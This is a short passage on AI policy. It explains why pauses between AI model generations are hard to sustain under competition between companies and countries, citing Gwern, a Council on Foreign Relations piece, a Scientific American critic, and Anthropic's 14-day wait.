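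All these plans face the competition that Gwern described. If new models make research 1.5 times as fast and only one of two equal companies observes a 75-day wait, that company falls 25 days further behind with each generation. A national law would remove this disadvantage among the companies it covers, but not against those abroad. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* reports that Anthropic has said a meaningful slowdown would need the agreement of several leading laboratories in more than one country. Giansiracusa, a critic in Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*, saw "zero chance" of a slowdown even among American companies. That was before Anthropic adopted its 14-day wait, which slows Anthropic slightly and does not bind its rivals.
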